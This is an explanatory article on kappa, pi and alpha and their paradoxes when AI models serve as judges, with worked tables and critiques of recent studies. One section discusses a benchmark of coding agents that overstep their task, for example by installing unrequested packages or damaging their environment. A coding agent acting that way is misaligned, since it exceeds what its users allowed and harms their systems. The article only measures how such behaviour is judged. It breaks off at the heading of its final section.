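# Chance-corrected agreement between AI systems: kappa, its paradoxes and the alternatives

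## How chance-corrected agreement is calculated

Chance-corrected agreement measures how far raters (the people or systems assigning labels) give the same labels to the same items, beyond the agreement expected if they labelled independently. Psychologists, survey researchers and statisticians developed the main formulas between the 1950s and the 1970s for human raters, such as two doctors diagnosing the same patients. AI researchers now use them to check, for example, whether a language model's labels match a person's, or whether a model gives the same verdict when it reads the same text again. Cohen's kappa is the best known. Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are closely related to it, and all four give nearly equal values on many data sets. When they differ, it is usually because they define chance differently.

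### Kappa on a table of 100 answers

Suppose two AI judges (language models that grade other models' outputs) each label the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe.

| | Judge B: safe | Judge B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: safe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Judge A: unsafe | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The judges give the same label to 45 + 45 = 90 answers, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.90. The totals along the edges give the marginals, the share of items to which a rater assigns each label. Both judges use each label half the time.

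Ninety percent agreement is hard to compare with a percentage from another study. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of these statistics, give two reasons. Two raters who pick at random between two labels will agree on half the items, but with three labels they will agree on only a third, so a scheme with fewer labels gets a higher percentage by chance. Chance agreement is also higher when one label is much more common than the others.

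The remedy is to estimate how much agreement the two judges would reach if neither one's labels had anything to do with the other's. Judge A says "safe" on half the answers and so does judge B. If they were independent, both would say "safe" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the answers and both would say "unsafe" on another 0.25. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is the sum, 0.50. Kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.80$$

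The numerator is the agreement the judges reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. Independent judges would have agreed on about 50 answers, so about 50 more agreements were possible, and these judges reached 40 of them.

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0. Agreement below chance gives a negative value, with a minimum of $-p_e/(1-p_e)$ when the raters never agree. For these marginals, that minimum is −1. Kappa is lower than raw agreement whenever agreement is imperfect and $p_e$ is above zero. The teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* derives the gap, which is $p_e(1-p_o)/(1-p_e)$, or 0.10 in the example. The example's kappa of 0.80 therefore corresponds to disagreement on a tenth of the items, not a fifth.

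*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that $p_e$ follows from a particular model of how raters would assign labels in the absence of the agreement of interest. This baseline model, which statisticians call a null model, describes independent raters, and a different baseline model gives a different coefficient from the same table. The word "chance" is slightly misleading for $p_e$, since nobody measures it or assumes that the judges actually label at random.

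### Whose marginals?

William Scott published the first of the four coefficients, pi, in 1955. Jacob Cohen followed with kappa in 1960. Both use the formula above and both estimate $p_e$ from the labels the raters actually gave. Scott assumed that independent raters would all draw from one common distribution of labels, so pi pools the marginals of the two raters before squaring them. Cohen let each rater keep a separate distribution. If rater A gives label $k$ to a share $a_k$ of the items and rater B gives it to a share $b_k$, then

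$$p_e^{\pi} = \sum_k \left(\frac{a_k + b_k}{2}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad p_e^{\kappa} = \sum_k a_k\, b_k$$

In the table above, the judges have identical marginals, and pi and kappa are both exactly 0.80. In another example, judge B is much stricter and calls only 40 answers safe, while judge A calls 80 safe. Both say "safe" on 40 answers and "unsafe" on 20, and on the remaining 40 A says "safe" while B says "unsafe". Observed agreement is 0.60. Kappa's baseline is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, so kappa is 0.29. The pooled shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so pi's baseline is 0.52 and pi is 0.17.

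Pi can never exceed kappa, and the two are equal only when the raters have the same marginals. Some statisticians have criticized kappa for this, because at a fixed level of observed agreement it rises as the raters' marginals move apart, which seems to reward them for differing. Artstein and Poesio think the complaint is overstated, because $p_o$ and $p_e$ come from the same labels, so the marginals can't change while everything else stays fixed. In the example of the strict judge, where the marginals were 80 and 40, the two judges could have agreed on at most 60 answers. Kappa discounts part of the disagreement that comes from one rater being stricter.

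Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for the usual corpus work, where several people label the same small sample and then each labels a separate part of the rest. The researcher wants to know whether any competent coder would produce the same labels, so a difference in strictness should count fully against agreement. Kappa is better suited to judging how far to trust the labels on which two particular raters agree. They give the example of two stock analysts, one an optimist and the other a pessimist. The two will seldom agree, but when both say "buy", the advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two optimists.

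The case for treating raters as interchangeable is somewhat weaker with AI judges, since the model that labels the sample is often the same one that will label everything else. The case regains its full strength if the plan is to replace one judge with a cheaper one. In most studies the choice between pi and kappa makes little difference, because the gap between them shrinks as agreement rises and as the number of raters grows. In a study with 18 annotators, Artstein and Poesio found no difference beyond the third decimal place between pooled and separate marginals.

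### More than two raters

With three or more raters, "the share of items on which they agree" stops being well defined, because two may agree while the third does not. In 1971 Fleiss, in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, extended the method to any fixed number of raters per item, and the raters of one item need not be the raters of the next. His solution is to count pairs. If $n$ raters label item $i$, and $n_{ik}$ of them choose label $k$, the agreement on that item is the share of rater pairs that match:

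$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

If three judges split two to one on an item, one of their three pairs matches, so the item's agreement $P_i$ is 1/3. Observed agreement $p_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items. Chance agreement $p_e$ is $\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of all raters' labels that are $k$. Fleiss' kappa is then $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, as in the general formula. For example, three judges might label 100 answers, agreeing unanimously that 40 are safe and 40 are unsafe, and splitting two to one on the other 20, with a safe majority on ten and an unsafe majority on ten. Then $p_o$ is 0.80 + 0.20 × 1/3 = 0.867, $p_e$ is 0.50, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.73.

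Fleiss called his coefficient kappa, but it pools the raters' marginals, so it is really Scott's pi for many raters. Davies and Fleiss published a many-rater extension of Cohen's kappa in 1982, but researchers use it much less. The "kappa" reported for a panel of models is almost always the pooled version, though it's worth checking.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff worked in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, and developed alpha from about 1970. Alpha starts from disagreement:

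$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two labels on the same item. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn from all the labels, regardless of item. When labels either match or don't, this is the same idea as pi, expressed in terms of disagreement instead of agreement.

For two raters and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form. Let $n$ be the total number of labels, $n_s$ and $n_u$ the numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and $o_{su}$ the number of items on which the raters differ. The 100 answers carry 200 labels, 100 of each kind, and the judges differ on ten answers:

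$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\, o_{su}}{n_s\, n_u} = 1 - \frac{199 \times 10}{100 \times 100} = 0.801$$

The extra thousandth is a correction for small samples. If the first label drawn from the pile of 200 is "safe", 100 of the remaining 199 are "unsafe", so the chance of a mismatch is 100/199, slightly more than a half. Pi is calculated as if the first label were put back before the second was drawn. Menzner and Leidner show that with complete data, alpha differs from the pooled coefficient only in that its expected disagreement is larger by a factor of $M/(M-1)$, where $M$ is the number of labels. The correction hardly matters with 200 labels, but with 40 it shows in the third decimal.

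| Both safe / only A safe / only B safe / both unsafe | $p_o$ | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 5 / 5 / 45 | 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| 9 / 1 / 1 / 9 | 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| 40 / 40 / 0 / 20 | 0.60 | 0.286 | 0.167 | 0.171 |

*DeepSurvey* (2026) compares an AI judge with human experts on labels of "A", "B" or "Tie". It uses Cohen's kappa for pairs of raters and Fleiss' kappa for the whole panel. It uses Fleiss' kappa instead of alpha because every item has the same number of labels and none is missing, so alpha would have added almost nothing.

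Alpha is worth the extra effort when labels are missing or ordered. Fleiss' formula needs the same number of labels on every item, whereas alpha accepts any number from two upwards. It drops items with a single label because there is no other label to compare. If one judge in a panel occasionally returns an unusable reply, the researcher need not discard the other judges' labels for those items.

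Order enters through a distance function, a rule for how bad each kind of disagreement is. For unordered labels every mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores the distance is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 weighs sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. For ranks, where the steps may not be equal in size, Krippendorff lets the distance depend on how often raters used the ranks:

$$\delta^2_{ck} = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

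Here $n_g$ is the number of labels at rank $g$. If raters used rank 1 nine times, rank 2 thirteen times and rank 3 ten times, the distance from 1 to 3 is (32 − 9.5)² = 22.5² = 506.25. Cohen's weighted kappa, published in 1968, gives two raters partial credit in a similar way.

The choice of distance can change alpha considerably. Krippendorff calculates it for a small data set in which four observers label twelve items, with seven labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as names, 0.815 if they are ranks, 0.849 if they are numbers on an evenly spaced scale and 0.797 if they are quantities with a true zero. All four values are valid, so a reader who sees "alpha = 0.8" also needs to know which distance was used. Artstein and Poesio warn that the freedom to choose a distance makes the values harder to interpret.

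Recent evaluations of AI show the effect. In the translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026), three AI judges scored 300 items on a five-point scale. Their scores matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time, and ordinal alpha was 0.82. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, and Fleiss' kappa was lower than ordinal alpha for both qualities they scored. Fleiss' formula counts a 1 against a 2 as a complete disagreement, and the raters often split between 1 and 2 on correctness.

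### How high is high?

The verbal scale that most papers use comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| Verbal label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| almost perfect | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| substantial | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| moderate | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| fair | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| slight | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| poor | negative |

Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these cut-offs. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and proposed them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients by how certain the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. The neurologists agreed on 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, which gives a kappa of 0.208, a value between the "slight" and "fair" bands.

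Content analysts use a stricter convention. Carletta, who in 1996 persuaded computational linguists to adopt chance-corrected agreement, repeated Krippendorff's early advice that values above 0.8 show good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". The two judges in the first table therefore have "substantial" agreement by one convention and fall exactly on a threshold in the other.

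A sample of 100 answers is too small to show which side of the line they belong on. The usual approximation for kappa's standard error is $\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/N}\,/\,(1-p_e)$, here 0.06, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.68 to 0.92. (For alpha, Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping, or recalculating the coefficient on many resamples of the data.) Such an interval is more useful than a test of whether kappa differs from zero. Cohen regarded beating chance as trivial, since anyone who relies on a set of labels needs far better agreement than that.

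### Four comparisons with models as raters

What a given value means also depends on who the raters are. Studies of AI make four different comparisons with these formulas.

Comparing an AI judge with a human tests whether the judge can replace the human. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses AI judges to assess replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Average Cohen's kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but on single criteria kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges with humans.

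Comparing AI judges with each other tests whether the choice of judge matters. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models assess the same chatbot answers on six yes-or-no safety criteria. They calculated alpha for the whole panel, Cohen's kappa for each pair and raw percentage agreement, and found high disagreement between judges. Even good agreement would not have shown that the judges could replace people. In *M-GATE*, the average correlation was about 0.83 between two AI judges, but about 0.65 between an AI judge and a human.

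Researchers can also measure a model's agreement with itself by running it several times on the same items and treating each run as a separate rater. *iRULER* (2026) did this with five runs per essay at temperature 0, the least random setting, and alpha was at least 0.82 on every criterion. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three runs on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot tasks, gave an alpha of 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for Deepseek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 reached the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of the cases. Low values like these count against a judge, but high values don't establish that its scores are right, because a model can repeat the same wrong score in every run. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) evaluates a judge's consistency separately from its match with human ratings.

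The remaining comparison measures how similar two models' answers are on questions with known correct answers, such as those in a multiple-choice exam. Kappa, pi and alpha are poorly suited to this comparison. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give two reasons for not using them without modification.

The letters "A" and "B" on an exam are arbitrary labels, unlike "safe" and "unsafe", so whoever writes the exam can change the marginals by shuffling the options. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly, spread their wrong answers evenly over the other options, and agree with each other on 90% of the questions. If the correct answer is always A, chance agreement is 0.81 and Cohen's kappa is 0.46. If the options are shuffled so that the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions,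 chance agreement is 0.25 and kappa is 0.87, even though the models give the same answers.

The other reason applies even where the labels are real categories. Scott, Cohen and Krippendorff built their coefficients for human coding, in which there is no answer key. When coders sort newspaper articles by topic, for example, their agreement is the main evidence that the categories can be applied consistently. The formulas therefore have no term for accuracy. On an exam, accuracy itself causes agreement. Two models that each get 90% of the questions right must give the same answer to at least 80% of them, even if they have nothing else in common.

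## Why kappa falls when one label is rare

The two judges who agreed on 90 of 100 answers had a kappa of 0.80 partly because each of them called half the answers unsafe. AI judges usually look for something much rarer, such as a harmful chatbot reply or a coding agent damaging the computer it runs on. When one label is rare, the same 90% agreement can give a kappa of 0.44, or even one slightly below zero. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti, writing for medical researchers in 1990, called this a paradox. They also described a second paradox, in which two raters who favor opposite labels can get a higher kappa than two who favor the same label.

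### The two paradoxes

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare agreement measures on fourteen tables of yes-or-no labels. Four of these tables, each with 100 items, are enough to show both effects.

| Both yes / only A yes / only B yes / both no | A's "yes" total | B's "yes" total | $p_o$ | $p_e$ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
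| 90 / 5 / 5 / 0 | 95 | 95 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| 45 / 15 / 25 / 15 | 60 | 70 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 25 / 35 / 5 / 35 | 60 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The top two rows show the first paradox. In the 85/5/5/5 table, each rater says "yes" to 90 items. Independent raters with the same marginals would agree on 82 items. These raters agreed on 90, which is 8 of the 18 additional agreements possible. In the 90/5/5/0 table, independent raters would agree on 90.5 items, slightly more than the actual 90, so kappa is negative. The two tables differ in only five items, which both raters called "no" in the first and "yes" in the second.

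The bottom two rows show the second paradox. Each pair of raters agrees on 60 items. In one pair, both raters say "yes" more often than "no", while in the other, A says "yes" to 60 items and B to 30. The pair with opposed marginals has twice the kappa. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* gives exact conditions for this.

With two labels, one expression accounts for both effects. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced two indices for such tables in 1993. The prevalence index, $PI$, is the share of items that both raters call "yes" minus the share that both call "no". The bias index, $BI$, is the share that only A calls "yes" minus the share that only B does. A little algebra then gives

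$$p_e = \frac{1 + PI^2 - BI^2}{2}$$

Chance agreement rises as one label becomes dominant and falls as the raters' marginals differ more. For the 85/5/5/5 table, $PI$ is 0.80 and $BI$ is zero, so $p_e$ is (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82. For the 25/35/5/35 table, $PI$ is −0.10 and $BI$ is 0.30, so $p_e$ is (1 + 0.01 − 0.09)/2 = 0.46.

This calculation makes the second paradox look less strange. If one rater says "yes" to 60 items and the other to 30, they can agree on at most 70, and chance would give them 46. This pair reached 14 of the 24 possible agreements above chance. The other pair could have agreed on as many as 90 items, and chance would have given them 54, so they reached 6 of a possible 36. Opposed marginals explain only part of the difference in kappa. Scott's pi has no bias term, since it pools the marginals, but it still rises from 0.12 for the other pair to 0.19 for the pair with opposed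 marginals. Roughly half of kappa's increase occurs because the pair with opposed marginals used the two labels more evenly overall.

Pi is also subject to the first paradox. It equals kappa in the top two rows, where the raters' marginals are identical, and *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment (2002)* describes both coefficients as highly sensitive to how common the trait is. The first paradox is the more serious of the two for AI evaluation, because competent judges will produce such tables whenever they look for something rare.

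### The effect of the base rate

Suppose two AI judges label answers as safe or unsafe, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of truly unsafe answers that a judge labels unsafe, and specificity, $Sp$, is the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe. The base rate, $b$, is the share of all answers that are truly unsafe. Suppose also that, among answers with the same true label, the judges make errors independently.

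Each judge then flags a share $m$ of all answers, made up of correct flags and false alarms:

$$m = b\,Se + (1-b)(1-Sp)$$

Both judges flag the same answer with probability $b\,Se^2 + (1-b)(1-Sp)^2$. If their labels had nothing to do with each other, that probability would be $m^2$. The difference between the two simplifies to $b(1-b)(Se+Sp-1)^2$. The judges agree beyond chance on "safe" by the same amount, so $p_o - p_e$ is twice this difference. Since $1 - p_e$ is $2m(1-m)$, the twos cancel and

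$$\kappa = \frac{b(1-b)\,(Se+Sp-1)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

The factor $b(1-b)$ measures how much the answers truly differ in safety. It is largest when half of them are unsafe and shrinks towards zero as unsafe answers become rare. The denominator measures how much the judges' labels differ, and false alarms keep it from shrinking as fast. Kappa falls because, when the answers hardly vary, most of the variation in the labels comes from error.

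The following table applies the formula to 10,000 answers, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%.

| Base rate | Both flag | One flags | Neither flags | $p_o$ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,100 | 1,800 | 4,100 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 500 | 1,800 | 7,700 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 180 | 1,800 | 8,020 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

The judges are equally accurate in all three rows and raw agreement stays at 82%, while kappa drops from "substantial" to "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale. The drop reflects a practical problem, because each judge's flags become less reliable as unsafe answers become rarer. At a base rate of 50%, one flag in ten is wrong. At a base rate of 1%, each judge flags 1,080 answers, of which only 90 are unsafe, so eleven flags in twelve are wrong.

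False alarms cause most of the drop in kappa. At the 1% base rate, two judges that each caught every unsafe answer but raised false alarms on 10% of the safe ones would have a kappa of only 0.08. If they caught 90% and cut false alarms to 1%, kappa would be 0.42. To get back to 0.64 while still catching 90%, they would need a false-alarm rate below 0.4%. A low kappa on a rare harm is therefore often a sign of false alarms, and it is weak evidence of how many harmful cases the judges miss.

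When the two error rates differ, the fall in kappa also depends on which label is rare. One of the settings that Shankar and Bangdiwala plot has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, which describes a judge that misses many positives but rarely raises a false alarm. The formula gives two such judges a kappa of 0.37 when 10% of the items are positive and 0.16 when 90% are.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, warn that the paradox occurs when one outcome's prevalence exceeds 60%. That threshold seems too low. For judges with 90% sensitivity and specificity, kappa is 0.64 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.63 at 60%, 0.53 at 80% and 0.39 at 90%. The decline is gradual and steepens as prevalence rises.

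Kappas from samples with different base rates are therefore hard to compare. A researcher who adds unsafe answers to a test set until they make up half of it can raise kappa from 0.07 to 0.64 without changing the judges. The formula also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so judges that make the same mistakes will have a higher kappa than it gives.

### Positive and negative agreement

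Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed a remedy in the second of their 1990 papers, which was to report agreement on each label separately. Let $a$ be the number of items that both raters call "yes", $d$ the number that both call "no", and $u$ the number on which they differ. Then

$$p_{pos} = \frac{2a}{2a+u} \qquad\qquad p_{neg} = \frac{2d}{2d+u}$$

Positive agreement, $p_{pos}$, is the share of all the "yes" labels, from either rater, that the other rater matched. Negative agreement does the same for "no". (The formula for $p_{pos}$ is the same as that of the F1 score, which machine-learning researchers use to compare a classifier with an answer key.)

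| Both yes / only A yes / only B yes / both no | Kappa | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 / 0 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 45 / 15 / 25 / 15 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 25 / 35 / 5 / 35 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The 90/5/5/0 table is not paradoxical in this form, since the raters used "no" ten times between them and never on the same item. High raw agreement hides this because all of it is on "yes".

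*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends that doctors use these two figures instead of kappa. It classes percentage agreement as an absolute measure and kappa as a relative one. A doctor who wants to know how likely a colleague is to give the same diagnosis needs an absolute measure. Kappa measures how well raters tell the items of a sample apart, so its value depends on how much those items differ.

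The two kinds of measure are closely connected, though. When the raters have the same marginals and each gives a label to a share $m$ of the items, independent raters would match each other on that label a share $m$ of the time. Correcting positive agreement for this gives kappa exactly:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{pos} - m}{1 - m}$$

In the 85/5/5/5 table, agreement on "no" is 0.50 and each rater uses "no" for a tenth of the items, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.44. The same calculation for "yes" gives (0.944 − 0.90)/0.10, which is also 0.44. When a label is so rare that $m$ is close to zero, kappa nearly equals agreement on that label.

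The separate figures have no correction for chance, so they should be compared with the agreement that independent raters would reach. Agreement of 0.94 is barely above that level for a label that both raters use 90% of the time, while 0.50 is far above it for a label they use 10% of the time. For the two AI judges, agreement on "unsafe" is 0.82, 0.36 and 0.17 at base rates of 50%, 5% and 1%. At 1%, independent judges would have reached 0.11.

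### An artefact or the more honest figure?

Researchers who find high agreement but a low kappa tend either to disregard the low kappa as an artefact or to consider it the less misleading of the two numbers.

In a study by Zec and colleagues, three evaluators read reports of 57 clinical trials and recorded, among other things, whether each trial had randomized individuals or whole communities. They agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04. When they judged whether each trial was of good quality, agreement was 87% and kappa was 0.74. Zec and colleagues conclude that kappa is misleading on the randomization question, and recommend always using AC1, a coefficient with a lower baseline for chance agreement.

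Their own data make the other view more plausible. One evaluator never used the label "community", while the other two used it for four and six trials, and the counts allow for only one trial that both of them labelled this way. These labels would have been of little use for identifying the trials that randomized communities. On a third question, the trial's design, agreement was 72% and kappa was 0.23. Zec and colleagues themselves say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognize the less common designs, so kappa was low because of a real failure in the labelling.

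*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* argues against raw agreement using the example of an observer who answers "no" every time. This observer agrees on 80% of the subjects with a colleague who often says "no". Another observer, who examines the subjects, agrees with the same colleague equally often, so raw agreement doesn't distinguish the two observers.

So raw agreement can be high even if a rater cannot recognize the rare label. A kappa near zero means that the sample contains no sign that the raters can separate the rare items from the rest. They may or may not be able to do so on other items, and the answer varies across three 2026 studies that included language models as raters.

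#### Violations by coding agents

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their task, for instance by installing packages nobody asked for. Language-model judges assess four of its eleven kinds of misbehaviour. To validate the judges, three people labelled 200 agent runs, and the researchers compared each judge's labels with the majority label of the three.

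| Agreement / kappa with the human majority | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the right files | 96.5% / 0.85 | 85.0% / 0.08 | 85.0% / −0.01 |
| Following instructions | 72.0% / 0.37 | 68.5% / −0.12 | 70.5% / −0.03 |
| Leaving the environment intact | 92.5% / −0.01 | 98.0% / −0.01 | 74.0% / −0.01 |
| Not exhausting resources | 93.5% / −0.02 | 98.0% / −0.01 | 48.0% / 0.01 |

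Do and colleagues attribute the negative kappas largely to the prevalence paradox. Violations of the last two kinds were rare, so $p_e$ was close to 1 and a few disagreements were enough to push observed agreement below it. They describe the judges' agreement with humans as strong on every row except instruction following.

Their arithmetic is right, but the low kappas reflect a real problem with the judges. With only 200 runs, the percentages and kappas together determine most of the underlying counts. The environment figures fit only if the human majority found a single violation and none of the three judges flagged that run. Gemini flagged 14 other runs, Claude 3 and DeepSeek 51. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the humans 99.5% of the time, more often than any of the three. The resource figures imply three violations. DeepSeek flagged two of them, along with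 103 other runs, and Gemini and Claude missed all three.

File reading is the clearest test of whether a rare label explains a low kappa, because all three judges labelled the same runs and so had the same base rate. The figures imply that 29 of the 200 runs had the rarer label. Gemini matched 23 or 24 of these, Claude two and DeepSeek none. Rarity can't explain why one judge has a kappa of 0.85 and the others are near zero. Agreement of 85% isn't strong here either, since giving every run the common label would have achieved 85.5%. On instruction following, chance agreement for Claude works out at about 0.72, which is too far from 1 for the paradox to explain a kappa of −0.12.

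Do and colleagues chose Gemini as the benchmark's judge. The validation supports that choice for file reading, but much less for environment integrity, where the human majority disagreed with all 14 of Gemini's flags in the sample. The benchmark still relies on Gemini to report environment integrity violations in as many as 53% of one agent's runs on system tasks.

#### Requests for malicious code

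Low kappa looks more like an artefact of a rare label in *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), which sorted 6,675 prompts from eight collections of malicious requests by whether each asks for working code or for information. Five language models from five companies rated the prompts, and each prompt took the majority label. There were no human labels for comparison. Fleiss' kappa was 0.767 overall but slightly negative in four collections where the majority label was "code" for more than 99% of the prompts.

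| Collection | Prompts | Average agreement between judges | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 160 | 0.850 | −0.081 |

Young and Moody call these kappas uninformative. They suggest reporting observed agreement alongside kappa, or instead of it, when one label covers more than 95% of a collection.

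RedCode, a set of tasks for agents that run code, shows how such a value arises. The five judges were unanimous on 100 of its prompts and split four to one on the other 60. No prompt received two votes for "information", so agreement on that label was zero. If five independent judges had each given the label at the same overall rate, at least two of them would have chosen it on about eight prompts.

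How much this matters depends on whether any RedCode prompt really does ask for information. If none does, the 60 dissenting votes are isolated errors and the judges had nothing to separate. The other collections provide some evidence on this. In three where both kinds of request are common, the same five judges had kappas of 0.664, 0.768 and 0.910, so they clearly can distinguish the two. (The overall 0.767 is weaker evidence. The collections differ so much in their mix of labels that a judge could earn agreement beyond chance just by recognizing which collection a prompt came from.)

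The judges' performance elsewhere makes it seem fair to discount the negative kappas here. Observed agreement could not have justified this, because five judges that answered "code" without reading the prompt would have reached 100% agreement on every collection in the table.

Kappa is undefined when both raters give the same single label to every item. Young and Moody also compared their panel's majority labels with those of an earlier panel that shared no judges with theirs. On MalwareBench and RMCBench, both panels had labelled every prompt "code", so $p_o$ and $p_e$ were both 1 and kappa was zero divided by zero.

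#### Brands that neither model recommends

In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) prefer kappa to raw agreement, at least in part. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both with web search, for product recommendations, and looked at the cases in which neither company's models recommended a given brand. Each failure belongs to one of three stages: the brand never appeared in the search or the answer, the search found it but the answer left it out, or the answer mentioned it without recommending it.

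Two AI judges, one from each provider, picked out the brand names, and a fixed rule then assigned the stage, so the paper is wrong to say that the two providers "diagnose" the same failure. Kappa here compares the behaviour of two groups of models, and the same two judges processed both groups. A brand counted as present only if both judges noticed it, so names they overlooked would push both groups towards the first stage and increase the agreement.

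The two companies' models failed at the same stage in 95.1% of 7,763 cases. Nearly all the failures were at the first stage, 96.8% for OpenAI's models and 96.1% for Anthropic's, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, was 93.0% and kappa was 0.29. Jack and colleagues call kappa "more honest" about the strength of the agreement. They add that the stages match in only 14.9% of the 450 cases that remain after excluding the 7,313 in which both companies' models failed at the first stage.

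That last figure slightly understates agreement, because it leaves out most of the agreements but keeps all the disagreements. Taken separately, agreement is 98% on the first stage, 13% on the second and 38% on the third. Both sides reached the third stage in 46 cases, when about two would be expected if they were independent. The models' rarer failures coincide far more often than they would by chance, but usually they don't coincide, so a kappa of 0.29 is a reasonable summary.

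Jack and colleagues nevertheless rest their main conclusion on raw agreement, which rises from 81.2% for the best-known brands to 99.6% for regional ones. They argue that agreement would be flat across these groups if skewed labels alone produced it. This doesn't follow, because the skew also grows. Both sides failed at the first stage in 76.8% of cases for the best-known brands and in 99.6% for regional ones. Even independent raters would agree more often as the skew increased.

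Kappa can stay fairly high even when labels are skewed, as another of their comparisons shows. A smaller and a larger OpenAI model gave the same stage in 98.3% of 241 cases, and kappa was 0.79. Chance agreement works out at about 92%, nearly as high as the 93% in the comparison between the two companies. A skewed sample limits how far agreement can rise above chance, but raters who recognize the rare cases can still achieve most of the possible improvement.

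### A few items can decide the value

The 0.79 rests on just four disagreements. The stronger objection to kappa on skewed data is that it depends almost entirely on a handful of items. In the coding-agent study, Claude missed the only environment violation. If it had flagged that run as well as the three it did flag, its agreement with the humans would have risen from 98.0% to 98.5%, and its kappa from −0.01 to 0.40. Neither value would be a sound basis for trusting or rejecting Claude as a judge, because one violation is too few to show how many it would miss in a hundred.

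A high $p_e$ inflates kappa's standard error. For the 85/5/5/5 table, the standard error is 0.17, nearly three times as large as for the judges who used each label half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77. Zec and colleagues report an interval from −1 to 1 for their kappa of 0.04, which is the full range of possible values.

A larger sample helps mainly because it contains more of the rare items. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 200 contains about two unsafe answers, and a sample of 10,000 contains about 100. Researchers can also collect extra unsafe answers, which gives a much better estimate of how often the judges catch them. But kappa and positive agreement from this enriched sample no longer apply to ordinary traffic. For the judges with 90% sensitivity and specificity, positive agreement would be 0.82 in a balanced sample and 0.17 in ordinary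 traffic with a 1% base rate.

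## Coefficients proposed in place of kappa

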